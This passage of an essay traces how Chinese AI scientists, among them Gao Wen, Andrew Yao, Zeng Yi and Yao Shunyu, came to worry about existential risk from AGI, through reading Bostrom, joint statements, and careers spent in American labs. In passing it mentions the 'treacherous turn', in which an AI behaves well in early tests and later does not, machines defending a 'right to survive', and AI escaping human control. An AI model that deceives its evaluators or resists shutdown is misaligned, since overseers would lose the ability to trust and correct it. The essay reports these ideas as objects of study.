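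The best evidence is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), the Peking University paper that called catastrophe the inevitable default result of an intelligence explosion. Gao Wen co-wrote it, and it appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Its 23 references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, Asimov's *I, Robot* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author was Dario Amodei. The paper cites Bostrom five times in the text, more often than any other writer on this subject, so the resemblance between its phrase and his chapter title is not a coincidence.

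Gao and his colleagues adopt much of Bostrom's argument along with his vocabulary. They warn of a treacherous turn, and conclude that people can't judge from good behaviour in early tests whether an AGI will be reliable later. They go through Bostrom's four ways of giving a machine safe motives, from writing rules to having it work out the right standard for itself. They also repeat his example of the machine that makes people smile by stimulating their muscles. Their other references are mainly Chinese, including several articles by Huang Tiejun, a Peking University computer scientist who wants to build AGI by imitating the brain. They describe a dispute among Chinese researchers in 2018, when one leading scientist advised against active research on AGI and Huang disagreed. Gao and his colleagues thought that Chinese universities and companies were paying more attention to developing AI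 and less to making AGI safe.

Here the exposure came through reading, and a published statement of the belief followed, with no sign of any rationalist circle in Beijing. That doesn't prove Bostrom changed anyone's mind, since authors who were already worried would also have looked for a book that made their case. Gao was the most senior of several authors, so some of the sentences may be someone else's.

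Gao's later remarks show how far someone can accept the argument while rejecting the American conclusion. In December 2026, he told the Hong Kong forum that development was paramount, but he still wanted to restrict the kind of systems that the 2021 paper is about.

The other scientists had more personal contact. Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang co-wrote the *Science* article on losing control of AI, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), with Bengio, Hinton and others. Yao and Zhang also signed a statement with Russell and Bengio in 2024. Wasil and Durgin report that it said unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". An earlier statement from the same series of meetings called for AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

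Yao and Zhang probably did not learn to worry about existential risk during their years in America. Yao taught at Stanford and Princeton but moved to Tsinghua in 2004, before LessWrong existed. Zhang worked for Microsoft and was president of Baidu until 2019, and he speaks about existential risk now that he is a professor. Zeng Yi, who trained in Beijing, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI in May 2023, organised by an American safety group. In July he told the United Nations Security Council that AI carries that risk.

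Their signatures show contact and belief at about the same date, but not which came first. Organisers invite people who are likely to sign, and the discussions beforehand may then turn a vague concern into the wording of the final text. To establish the order, a historian would need what these men wrote about AI in the years before anyone invited them. Fang Binxing's 2020 remark about machines defending their "right to survive" suggests that some Chinese scientists were thinking along these lines earlier, though there is no evidence of whom he had read.

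### Researchers who moved between the countries

Thousands of Chinese-born researchers have worked in American labs, and some have gone home, which provides a rough natural experiment. If people come to believe in AGI risk because their colleagues do, a researcher's belief should grow after joining a lab where many people worry about it, and perhaps fade after leaving.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent is the best-known returnee. Yu's *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent* (2026) reports that he was born in 1998, studied at Tsinghua and Princeton, and joined OpenAI in 2024 to work on agents. His Tsinghua programme, the Yao Class, is named after its founder, Andrew Yao, but Yao Shunyu graduated years before Andrew Yao's public warnings. At a Tencent conference in June 2026, he said he had joined the company because he found so many good problems and products there,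 according to Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent's AI Journey* (2026). NDTV also quotes him as saying that he wants to build a long-term AGI organisation in China.

At the AGI-Next summit in January, Yao described AI that improves itself. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said Claude had already written 95 per cent of the code for the Claude project and so was helping to make itself better. Amodei sees this as the start of something that might run out of control. Yao called it "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap", and worried mainly about how anyone would recognise a real breakthrough in self-learning.

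He has since given his own warning at a scientific conference in Hong Kong, days after Tencent released its Hy4 model. He said that the cyber abilities of AI models, and soon their biological ones, would become able to do real harm in the wrong hands. He asked Chinese companies, and any company that releases open models, to take safety seriously, according to *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Tencent said it had removed material on exploiting software flaws from Hy4's training data, and that the model's biological abilities were well below the company's own threshold for high risk.

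Cyberattacks and biology are two of the main dangers that OpenAI tests its models for, and it also sorts them by thresholds. Yao may have brought this approach home with him, but he could also have found it in China, where Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had by then written a similar framework. The reported warning concerns misuse by people. Yao hasn't publicly said that his year or so at OpenAI made him fear that AI could escape human control, and there is no known statement of what he thought before he went.

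Another researcher with the same name, a physicist, moved in the other direction. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) writes that he joined Anthropic in October 2024 and was excited to see his research improve a leading model immediately. He left within about a year for Google DeepMind. He attributes roughly 40 per cent of his decision to Anthropic's statements against China, which had called the country an "adversarial nation", though he believed most of his colleagues would disagree with them. Most of the other 60 per cent involved confidential matters. He does not say whether Anthropic changed his view of the danger. But his departure points to a flaw in the experiment, because the lab with the strongest culture of worry may also drive out some of the Chinese researchers whom that culture might have influenced.

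Lilian Weng's career is weak evidence that the workplace influences views on AGI risk. She took her first degree at Peking University and joined OpenAI in 2018 to work on robots. By her own account, the company asked her to rethink its safety systems after the release of GPT-4, and she built and led that team until she left in November 2024. That month she gave a talk about AI safety to a young audience at an event held by the Chinese video site Bilibili. But her job doesn't show what she believes, and much of her team's work concerned ordinary misuse.

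Neither these three careers nor more biographies like them can settle the matter, because selection happens at every step. Chinese students who go to America differ from those who stay. A graduate who worries about AGI risk may apply to Anthropic, and a calmer one to Meta. Those who return to China may be the ones who never felt at home among their American colleagues, or who favor racing to build AGI in China. Once back, they speak under the same political and commercial pressures as everyone else there. Even if every returnee sounded calm about AGI risk, nobody could tell whether living in China had calmed them, they had always been calm, or they had learned to keep quiet.

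The comparison should be between labs as well as countries. Yao Shunyu of Tencent told the AGI-Next audience that research cultures may differ more among American labs than between American and Chinese ones. He was talking about how labs choose problems, but the same is probably true of their views on AGI risk, given how much Anthropic and Meta disagree.

No published study seems to have followed researchers' risk beliefs from one job to the next. Starting one wouldn't be hard, because AI Impacts already asks where people took their first degree. It could compare graduates of Chinese universities who work in China with those who work in America, and survey the same people again after they move. The most valuable answers would come from final-year students at Tsinghua, before any lab has hired them.
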